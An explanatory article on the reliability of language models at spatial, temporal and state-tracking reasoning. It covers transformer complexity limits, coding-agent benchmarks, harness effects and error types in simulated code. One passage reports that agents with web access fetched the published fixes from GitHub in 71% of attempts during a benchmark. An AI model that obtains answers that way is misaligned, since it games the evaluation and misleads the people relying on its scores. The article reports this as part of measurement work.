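# How reliably language models reason about space, time and changing state, and where coding assistants go wrong

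## How language models answer questions and write code

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which programmers also use to write and repair software. The strongest models of late 2026 solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they still make errors on questions that depend on where things are, when things happen, or what condition a system is in after many steps. They make the same errors in code, where a reader can easily miss them because the code looks well written and often runs.

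Questions about space involve position and direction. If a walker heads north with a river on the left and then turns right twice, the river is now on the right. The same sort of reasoning is needed to work out whether a menu placed 40 pixels from the top of its box on a web page covers the button underneath. Questions about time involve dates, clocks and durations. For example, a train that leaves at 23:40 and takes 95 minutes arrives at 01:15 the next day, and a billing program needs a rule for which day comes one month after 31 January.

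The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that determines what happens next, such as the values of a program's variables. State tracking means working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of changes. People do this when they follow a ball under one of three cups while someone swaps them, or when they work out what a variable holds after a loop has run forty times.

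### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens (short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks, runs of spaces) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A neural network, usually of a design called the transformer, takes this sequence of numbers and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because of the random pick, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another. A maze typed out in characters, which a reader sees as rows and columns, reaches the network as one long sequence of tokens.

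The network's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage the training material is a very large body of text, program code included. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training nudges the weights so as to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum that is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a statement is true or a program works. Correct code scores well only to the extent that people tended to write correct code in similar places.

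The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. For programming, the check can be as simple as running the code against a set of tests.

Many models now write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a practice called chain of thought. For the night train, the steps might be "20 minutes to midnight, 75 minutes left, so 01:15." Each written step becomes input for the next, so the network does only a small part of the work at a time. This helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, which formally limits how long a series of changes it can follow without writing anything down.

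A model without tools can use only the question, the steps it has written and what its weights retain from training. A model with tools can also write a request in an agreed format, for example to run three lines of Python that add 95 minutes to a timestamp. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools, recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A working clock library can do the addition, but the model still has to choose the right start time and time zone.

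### Completion, chat and agents

A coding assistant is any language-model tool that proposes code. The forms in use differ mainly in who discovers that the code is wrong. With line completion, the assistant suggests the rest of a line or the next few lines at the cursor, and the programmer accepts with a keypress or keeps typing. In a chat, the programmer describes a problem, gets code with an explanation, and pastes the code into the project. In both cases, unless the product also has tools, the code first runs on the programmer's machine. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and reads the results itself, so it may discover a mistake before a person looks at the code.

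*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 recorded agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. In one of these bugs, a number-formatting function in Django, a toolkit for building websites, lost digits from high-precision decimals. The repair took one line. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2025, solved it in 37 steps. At each step the harness sent the model the history so far, ran the one command the model wrote in reply, and added the output to the history. Starting from the bug report, the agent browsed the project's files, reproduced the fault, made one edit, ran several rounds of checks and submitted the patch. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, took 36 steps in the same harness. It also found the right file, but it edited the file repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never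 ran the project's tests, although it had the same means of testing and repair.

### How graders decide what is correct

Graders usually score short-answer questions by exact match, which means the model's final answer has to equal the stored one. This method takes little effort but is sometimes too strict. For example, it marks "1.15 am" wrong when the stored answer is "01:15", unless someone has written a rule that treats them as equal.

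Code has to be graded differently because many programs can do the same job correctly, so graders run it against tests. The model or agent can read and run the visible tests while it works, but it cannot see the hidden tests, which are used for grading. The separation matters because an agent that writes its own tests tends to build any misunderstanding of the problem into them.

A bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, shows how this happens and is also a clear example of changing state. On some high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution setting and keeps the original value elsewhere. When a program saved such a figure, the saved copy contained the doubled value, and the library doubled it again on loading, so repeated saving and loading produced values of 200, 400, 800 and so on. Three lines of code that restore the original value before saving fix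 the bug, and human annotators had estimated that the task would take under 15 minutes. None of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied solved it. The best agent found the right file and identified the doubling, but then worked on four files of display code to try to prevent the doubling altogether. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that, for the twelve small bugs of this sort that no agent solved, the agents' repairs compiled and passed the agents' own tests but failed the hidden tests. The models in that dataset date from before February 2026, so the result is better evidence of the kind of error than of how often current models make it.

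Since a model's output varies from run to run, researchers often let it try more than once. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct, the usual estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no correct one. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. A developer who takes the first suggestion lives with the 30%. The higher figure is useful only to someone with a dependable way of recognising the correct attempt among the five.

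More attempts don't help with tasks a model never solves, and such tasks can be common. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the evaluation nonprofit METR publishes its measurements, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

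### A score belongs to a model and its harness

The harness provides the opening instructions and tools, shortens the history when it grows too long, and ends the run after some number of steps. All of this affects the score, yet published results usually name only the model, a practice that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticises. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

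Some gaps between harnesses are probably luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. No harness was best across the models, although some pairings did differ. OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not resume replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above one of them.

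Access to tools can change what a test measures. In early runs where the agents could reach the web, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the published fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

The choice of model still affects performance more than the choice of harness. A statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the spread between the best and worst models across many benchmarks was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the difference between harnesses shrank over successive generations of Claude models, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9.

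The harness does seem to affect how many tokens coding agents use and how they fail. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. In OpenHands-SDK, 6 runs with one model and 8 with the other ended in a plausible but wrong solution. None did in the other two harnesses, where unsuccessful runs mostly stopped before finishing or ran out of time. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but whether an agent gives up or submits a wrong answer matters a great deal to the person checking its work, even when the scores are equal.

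### How capable the models are

METR expresses ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The horizon measures difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

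*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a new set of longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other new models can complete work that would occupy a person for roughly a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

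The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Most human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

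SWE-bench Verified results also show how fast models are improving. In February 2026, the best submission failed more than 20% of the tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 422 of 447 tasks in Liu and Han's runs, and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, which they had set apart.

These are mostly self-contained software tasks whose success a machine can check, and training by reward also works best on such tasks. Models have a weaker record on other work. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave those two models and four others tasks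 from the group's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

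## Following a state that changes step by step

Five items start in the order 1 2 3 4 5. Swapping the items in positions 1 and 2 gives 2 1 3 4 5, and then swapping those in positions 2 and 3 gives 2 3 1 4 5. The same two swaps in the reverse order give 3 1 2 4 5. This is a small example of state tracking, and the result depends on the order of the steps.

Some sequences of changes are easier to follow because their order doesn't matter. The balance of an account after forty deposits is a sum, whatever order the deposits come in. The result of a series of swaps can depend on their order, so a solver has to account for each one at its place in the sequence. Leaving out any one swap from a list of a thousand makes the final order wrong. Changes whose order matters are common in program code, such as when two variables exchange values, threads share data, or a game moves every object many times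 a second.

The permutation group S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five items. Its word problem is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as a given sequence of them. Researchers use it as a test because each step is easy and a random guess is right less than 1% of the time. The problem also marks a boundary in the theory of what transformers can compute.

### What a transformer can work out in a single pass

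A transformer that answers without writing out steps passes its input through the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. Complexity theorists study this situation with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. They ask how a circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from input to output, has to grow with the input length n.

TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and they can have any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. The hardest step in a transformer layer is averaging n numbers of about log n bits each, which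 a few levels of majority gates can do. Because the number of layers is fixed, the circuit for the whole transformer has constant depth.

The class NC1 limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n. That is enough to track the five items, because a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1, meaning that a simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a sequence of permutations of five items. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) builds a series of experiments on this result. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve the word problem at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The standard conjecture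 is that they differ, in which case no transformer of fixed depth can answer immediately for inputs of every length.

Five is the smallest number of items for which this holds. With four, a solver can break the task into a fixed number of counting stages, and majority gates are well suited to counting.

The conjecture still appears to be open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory. Lee treated it as unproved on 18 November. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, and none of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1. In late November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof supplies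 no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't imply that a given model must fail on 1,000 swaps. Ten rounds of combining the swaps in pairs would cover them all, and large transformers have dozens of layers. Lee likewise cautions that the bound does not establish why a model gets a particular finite input wrong.

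### What written steps add, and what they cost

The limit applies only when a model answers immediately. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap has to work out only one change at each step.

How much this helps depends on the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with only about log n steps a transformer stays inside TC0, so in theory a few steps of reasoning before a long list don't help. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can solve the S5 word problem and track any other system with a fixed, finite set of states. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in n, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

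A model therefore has to write at least a few tokens per event. Lee measured this in November 2026 with documents that place five people in five rooms and then list up to 1,000 lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms". Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, which is close to 30 per swap at each length. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15,534 for 1,000. The longest documents took Sonnet a median of 136 seconds and Sol 314, at computed costs of $0.33 and $0.20 per document.

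Both models, and Claude Opus 5.5, gave the right room for every person in all five of the 1,000-swap documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each got four documents right, and Grok 4.7 got one. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and two large open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, got none. Nemotron hit its limit of 32,768 output tokens every time without reaching an answer. Five documents are too few to rank a model that scored five above one that scored four, and one of the documents happened to end with everybody back in their starting rooms, so a model could get it right without following the swaps. But a gap between five and zero is unlikely to be luck, and these models were all on sale in the same month.

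### Failures that the theory does not explain

Models also fail on very short inputs, where no theorem rules out a correct answer. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B sequences of two permutations of five items and asked for the result without visible reasoning, and it answered 3 of 100 correctly. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got 296 of 299 right with one permutation but only 2 of 299 with two. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a network of fixed depth could store all the answers, but the models had evidently not learned them. The 27B model usually copied the latest permutation as if it were the new state.

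When the same 27B model wrote out its steps, it got 96 of 100 two-event sequences right, and every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 events. At 64 events, the final state was right in 24 of 25 cases. The model wrote a fully correct sequence of states in 6 of 8 cases at 128 events and in 1 of 4 at 256. None of these runs reached an output limit. The model used well over 200 tokens per event, far more than the theory requires, and still made errors in some sequences.

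A benchmark called StateBench helps to separate the two sorts of difficulty, because it contains tasks on both sides of the theoretical line. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, describe four levels of task in terms of what a program does to its variables:

- Write-once tasks set each variable a single time, as in `let x = 4`. A solver only has to find that line.
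- Overwrite tasks set variables repeatedly to new constants, so the last line that mentions a variable decides its value.
- Increment tasks also change a variable by reference to itself, as in `x = x + 5`. A solver can find the last constant and add up everything after it.
- Swap tasks exchange the values of variables, and include the S5 word problem.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, one idealised type of transformer can solve the first three levels at any length in a single pass, but not the fourth. Under stricter assumptions about numerical precision, transformers can solve only write-once tasks or some of the overwrite tasks. The benchmark generates all four versions from the same source and keeps the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same, so a difference in score comes from the kind of change, not the length of the text.

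Petty and colleagues first trained small models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. The transformers learned the write-once and overwrite tasks at the training lengths but did not work reliably on longer sequences. The better variant stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. On swap tasks, the transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Recurrent models called Gated DeltaNet, which update a memory at every token, solved write-once, overwrite and increment tasks at every length tested. On swap tasks, the best recurrent models also failed beyond about ten times the training length, although a network of that design can in principle solve them at any length. A proof that suitable weights exist is therefore weak evidence that training will find them.

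The researchers then tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in 2026. These models did well on write-once and overwrite tasks, but on increment and swap tasks they fell to chance level once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. In theory, even a model that answers immediately can track increments, so the failures on increment tasks come from what the models learned or how long they worked.

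Lee reran part of the benchmark and found that some of the failures came from models running out of output tokens. On 30 increment problems with an input length of 32,000 tokens and a cap of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 solved all 17 that it finished and hit the cap on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol hit the cap on only 2 of the 30 but got just 1 right. With four times the cap and more reasoning effort, it got 4 right, and the number of swap problems it solved rose from 0 to 1. When allowed to write and run a program, Sol solved 25 of the 30 increment problems and 27 of the 30 swap problems.

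To find out how relevant puzzles of this kind are to real code, Petty and colleagues took short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding. They counted the steps in a run at which changing a variable's value could alter the final output. The functions fell into two main groups, one in which few steps mattered and one in which nearly all did. The second group resembles increment and swap tasks.

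### Invented commands and wrong values in simulated programs

Programmers and models both track state when they read code and predict its output. Some models are trained specifically to do this. A code world model learns from recordings of Python programs in which each executed line is followed by the values of the variables. Given a new program, it writes the next line to execute and the resulting values, and repeats this until the program ends. Because the model writes out every state, the limit on single-pass answers doesn't apply.

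*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, February 2026) tested one such model, CWM, on the S5 word problem, which involves tracking five values as they are shuffled. The problem was written as Python assignments with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps. CWM's accuracy dropped sharply with length and collapsed beyond 64 steps. GPT-5, a general-purpose model tested on the same sequences for comparison, also got worse as they grew longer. CWM mostly failed by writing down a command that was not the next one in the program, although the program was in the prompt. It then carried out the invented command correctly, but everything after that point was wrong.

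To check the diagnosis, Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, so CWM only had to predict the new values. Its accuracy at 128 steps was then 90%, or about one wrong update in 1,200 if errors are independent. This is persuasive evidence for CWM on this task, but Rahmani ran the test only on CWM, so it doesn't show why GPT-5 failed.

CWM has more trouble with updates that involve text strings. On 800 short Python functions from CruxEval, it predicted 85% of the outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but were involved in 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani then nested simple functions inside each other. With numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data, the model made no errors in 70 trials with functions nested five deep. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% at two deep to 25% at five deep. The model handled these string functions correctly 95% of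 the time when they were tested individually, so if its errors had been independent, its accuracy at five deep would have been about 79%.

The likely reason is how the tokenizer divides text. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in the string "a-.-.b" the same characters are grouped differently, so a model asked to split the string at the separator has no matching token in its input. Each string operation can also change how the result divides into tokens, which would explain why errors accumulate with depth.

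General-purpose reasoning models make a wider range of mistakes. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, asked DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet to predict what 427 Python programs would do. Each program came with five regular inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs that the model was supposed to recognise as invalid, for a total of 20,496 predictions across the four models. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. Across all four models, about 6% of predictions were wrong on regular inputs, 11% on edge cases and 9% on invalid inputs.

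The researchers read the failed reasoning on regular and edge inputs and sorted it into nine categories. The totals below combine their counts across all four models.

| Category | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gemini worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 | 670 |
| Indexing | Claude ran a loop whose range was empty | 127 |
| Misreported output | Gemini reached "aaayyyaba" and reported "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
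| Skipped statements | Gemini left out updates inside a loop | 113 |
| Unchecked facts or logic | Claude did not check whether 2639 is prime | 99 |
| Misread input | A model mistook the length of a string | 97 |
| Control flow | Gemini judged a false condition to be true | 89 |
| Built-in functions | Claude gave the wrong MD5 hash of an input | 55 |
| Hallucination | Gemini reported a timeout for a slow program that does finish | 34 |

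This differs from Rahmani's finding because the tasks differ. Nearly half of the failures Rahmani found are wrong values, and only about one in seven are skipped statements or control-flow errors, the two categories closest to taking the wrong next step. Every update in the S5 test copies five small values, so almost the only possible mistake is choosing the wrong next update. Ordinary programs require arithmetic, and edge cases require it on awkward numbers.

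The programs that models failed on did not differ significantly in length from the others and had fewer branches on average, so long or intricate code was not the main cause of failure. A short function with a huge number in it can be harder to simulate than a long one with small numbers. Code reviewers therefore have no reason to put extra trust in a model's account of what a function returns just because the function looks simple.

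Abdollahi and colleagues also tested a repair for 439 of the computation errors. They wrote a line of Python to do each failed calculation, ran it, and gave the model the correct value along with the correct part of its own reasoning. Wrong answers fell to 181. People had found the errors and written the calculations by hand, so the drop shows how much a correct value helps once someone knows where it is needed. It is less clear why 181 errors remained. In some cases the model failed to use the value in its reasoning, and in others it made a new mistake later.

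### Whether one error makes the next more likely

Small error rates compound over long runs. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that improvements that look marginal on short tasks can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

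They also found that the errors are not independent. In experiments that gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, leaving only the execution, models were more likely to make a mistake when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. The researchers call this self-conditioning and distinguish it from the general difficulty of long inputs. Larger models still showed this effect. Letting models reason before each answer reduced it and also let them complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

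Self-conditioning makes little difference in an exact task like the S5 word problem, because the first error already spoils the answer. It matters more in work that can recover from a slip, such as coding, where the harness keeps sending the agent the history of its own failed edits. It is uncertain how strong the effect is in the models of late 2026. The strongest ones all reason before answering, which should reduce it. Lee's long runs with Qwen3.8-27B don't settle the question, because the results mostly show how many runs stay free of errors, and self-conditioning can only begin after the first error.

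### Reading the events with the model and computing the state outside it

Models usually read a single event correctly, so one remedy is to have them do only that and let ordinary software track the state. Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, calls this arrangement an exact-state layer. The model names the change each event describes. The software, called the register, stores the current state as a whole number that stands for one of the 120 arrangements, and looks up the next state in a 120-by-120 table. The register can't drift or make arithmetic errors, so the final state is right whenever the model has read every event correctly.

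On the room-swap documents, the model received 50 lines at a time and returned the pair of people in each line. Lee tested seven models this way at every length, and all seven solved every document. Four of them, Terra, Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning alone. Sonnet 5.5 took 10 seconds instead of 136 and cost 55% less. Part of the speedup came from reading the 50-line chunks in parallel, since reading them one after another would have taken about 83 seconds.

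Lee got stronger results by using the model's internal activations. A small trained component, the selector, picked out the change from the activations of Qwen3.5-0.8B at the end of each event, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. It read every event correctly in all 299 texts of 43,687 events each. Without the selector and the register, the same model had failed on two events, although the selector had also been trained on labelled examples. On a fresh machine, 298 of 299 new texts passed. In the one that failed, a single misreading at event 278 left the state wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. In a further run, 472 of 473 passed. Lee has withheld the selector and its training recipe, so outsiders can repeat the room-swap experiment but not this one.

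Deciding what to do with a doubtful reading is harder than the arithmetic. In an early pilot, skipping events when the selector's reading was uncertain cut the share of correct final states from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. The later design keeps several possible states until new information rules some out. In a replay of 24 misreadings, this prevented the system from presenting a wrong state as certain, but in long texts it left the system unable to narrow the possibilities to a single state at 74% or more of the positions.

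The method is useful in few cases. The room-swap lines all follow one pattern, so a regular expression, a few characters of pattern-matching code, extracted the pairs and solved all 15 documents in a fraction of a millisecond each. Language models are worth using when the events are described in free prose, but the model's reading of them is then the weak point. On 500 comments from the issue trackers of open-source projects, a specially adapted model identified the recorded change in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that guessed from how often each value occurs.

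The register hurt performance in conversations. Without it, GPT-6.1 Terra correctly answered 94.7% of questions about facts that had changed during long chats, compared with 86.0% with it. In a test on booking dialogues, the rule for doubtful readings held back 1,288 changes, 1,162 of which were correct.

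## Reasoning about position, direction and layout

In Lee's room-swap documents a room is only a name, and a solver never needs to know where it is. Most questions about space also depend on how far apart things are, which way they face and whether they fit. Suppose a text describes a bedroom by listing the coordinates of its walls, its door and each piece of furniture. Questions about the room can call on four abilities:

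- Reading positions, for example finding the corners of the bed in the description.
- Computing distances and angles, such as the distance from the centre of the bed to the centre of the door.
- Changing the frame of reference, which means the viewpoint and axis conventions that give words such as "left" or "forward" their meaning. An example is deciding whether the window is to the left of a person lying in the bed.
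- Satisfying several placement constraints at once, for example finding a spot for a wardrobe where it overlaps nothing and lets the door open.

Models rarely misread positions that a text states outright, and they compute distances between simple shapes well. Their scores are lowest on placement constraints that involve the whole room. Scores on changes in frame of reference fall in between, but the errors are unusually uniform, with models from different companies picking the same wrong side.

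### Measuring and furnishing a room

*FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) tested 15 models with eight questions about each of 2,000 furnished rooms, described in structured text. Of these rooms, 200 came from a collection of homes that people designed in 3D. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the other 1,800, which passed a filter that removed implausible rooms, such as those with a sofa across the door. A program computed every correct answer from the coordinates. The models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all date from 2025 and worked without tools.

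In the generated rooms, the models averaged 75% to 95% on distances and angles. They averaged 60% to 85% when they had to judge whether a new item fits, what blocks a line of sight, or how far an object can slide before it hits something. Their averages were mostly between 5% and 45% for adding up the free floor area, finding the largest empty rectangle, and plotting a path that keeps a set distance from every object.

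Most of the errors on free floor area come from assuming that objects don't overlap. A television of 0.2 square metres on a cabinet of 0.6 square metres takes up no extra floor, but models tended to add the two areas together. Claude Sonnet 4 got 97.8% of the free-area questions right for kitchens, which contain few overlapping objects, but only 0.2% for living rooms. Some reasoning models avoided the mistake, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 83.3% on the same living rooms.

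Finding the largest empty rectangle requires searching through many positions and proportions and checking that each candidate overlaps no object. GPT-5-mini found it in 60.3% of the living rooms, and no other model did so in more than 30%.

Even distances became difficult in the rooms that people had designed, where the averages on distances and angles dropped to between 35% and 60%. The questions ask for the distance between the centres of two objects. In the generated rooms every object is a rectangle, so its centre is the average of its four corners. The human-designed rooms have irregular outlines with about 152 corners per room, compared with 41 to 47 in the generated ones, and a plain average gives too much weight to whichever side of an object has the most corners. For an outline with corners (xᵢ, yᵢ), the correct method first finds the area

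A = ½ Σ (xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ)

and then the horizontal coordinate of the centre,

x̄ = (1/6A) Σ (xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)(xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ),

with a matching formula for the vertical one. Models often chose this method and then slipped in the long sums.

Names can mislead a model about positions that the text states exactly. When Rodionov and colleagues swapped the labels of objects, so that a chair's coordinates might be labeled "sofa", scores on angles and lines of sight stayed the same, but gpt-oss-120b's score on sliding objects fell from 60.5% to 40.0%. Models sometimes moved the piece of furniture that resembled a sofa instead of the one labeled "sofa".

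### What a code interpreter fixed

If long sums are the problem, a model that can run code should do better. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 answer questions about 200 human-designed and 200 generated rooms, first unaided and then with a tool that runs Python. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Human-designed rooms, unaided | Human-designed rooms, with Python | Generated rooms, unaided | Generated rooms, with Python |
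|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two objects | 56 | 99 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Angle from one object to another | 55 | 96 | 92 | 99 |
| Whether a new item fits | 64.5 | 95 | 65 | 92.5 |
| What blocks a line of sight | 46.5 | 86.5 | 80 | 89 |
| How far an object can slide | 47 | 83.5 | 56.5 | 48 |
| Free floor area | 16 | 44 | 41 | 28.5 |
| Largest empty rectangle | 7.5 | 3 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Path that avoids all objects | 25 | 12.5 | 51 | 34 |

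Python almost eliminated the errors on distances and angles. It did not help with the largest rectangle, and it made paths worse in both kinds of room.

The failed programs did exact arithmetic but applied the wrong rule. In one room, a dishwasher could slide 1.96 metres, but GPT-4.1's program returned zero because it treated touching as colliding and the dishwasher already touched something. Another program tried only some of the possible rectangles and reported one of 5.57 square metres when one of 7.57 square metres was available.

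GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and models of late 2026 write much better programs, so the drops in the table are weak evidence of how those models perform. Any model can still make this type of mistake, because Python runs a program with a wrong collision rule without an error message.

### Left, right and the order of a cross product

*Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, published in June 2026 by Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes a benchmark of 80 questions of the sort that arise in games and augmented reality. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 93.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 92.5% and Kimi K2.6 got 90.0%. But all 16 models failed the same two questions. One required the left strafe vector, the direction in which a character moves when it steps to its left without turning. The other required the signed yaw, the angle through which a character has to turn to face a target,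 with a plus or minus sign to show whether the turn is to the left or right.

Both answers depend on the cross product, an operation that takes two directions and returns a third at right angles to both:

a × b = (a₂b₃ − a₃b₂, a₃b₁ − a₁b₃, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

Reversing the order of a and b reverses the result. Take a character whose forward direction is (0, 0, −1) and whose up direction is (0, 1, 0), in a world where the first coordinate increases to the character's right. Then

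forward × up = (0·0 − (−1)·1, (−1)·0 − 0·0, 0·1 − 0·0) = (1, 0, 0), which is right, and

up × forward = (1·(−1) − 0·0, 0·0 − 0·(−1), 0·0 − 1·0) = (−1, 0, 0), which is left.

According to Snap, most models used the wrong order and returned the right-hand vector instead of the left-hand one. Both vectors are horizontal, have length 1 and are perpendicular to the character's forward direction, so checking these properties would not catch the error.

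The yaw works similarly. If t is the direction of the target, and a positive angle means that the target is on the left, the formula is

yaw = atan2(up · (forward × t), forward · t),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and atan2 turns the two numbers into an angle. For a target directly to the left, t is (−1, 0, 0), forward × t is (0, 1, 0), and the yaw is +90 degrees. With t × forward it comes out as −90 degrees, and the character turns its back on the target.

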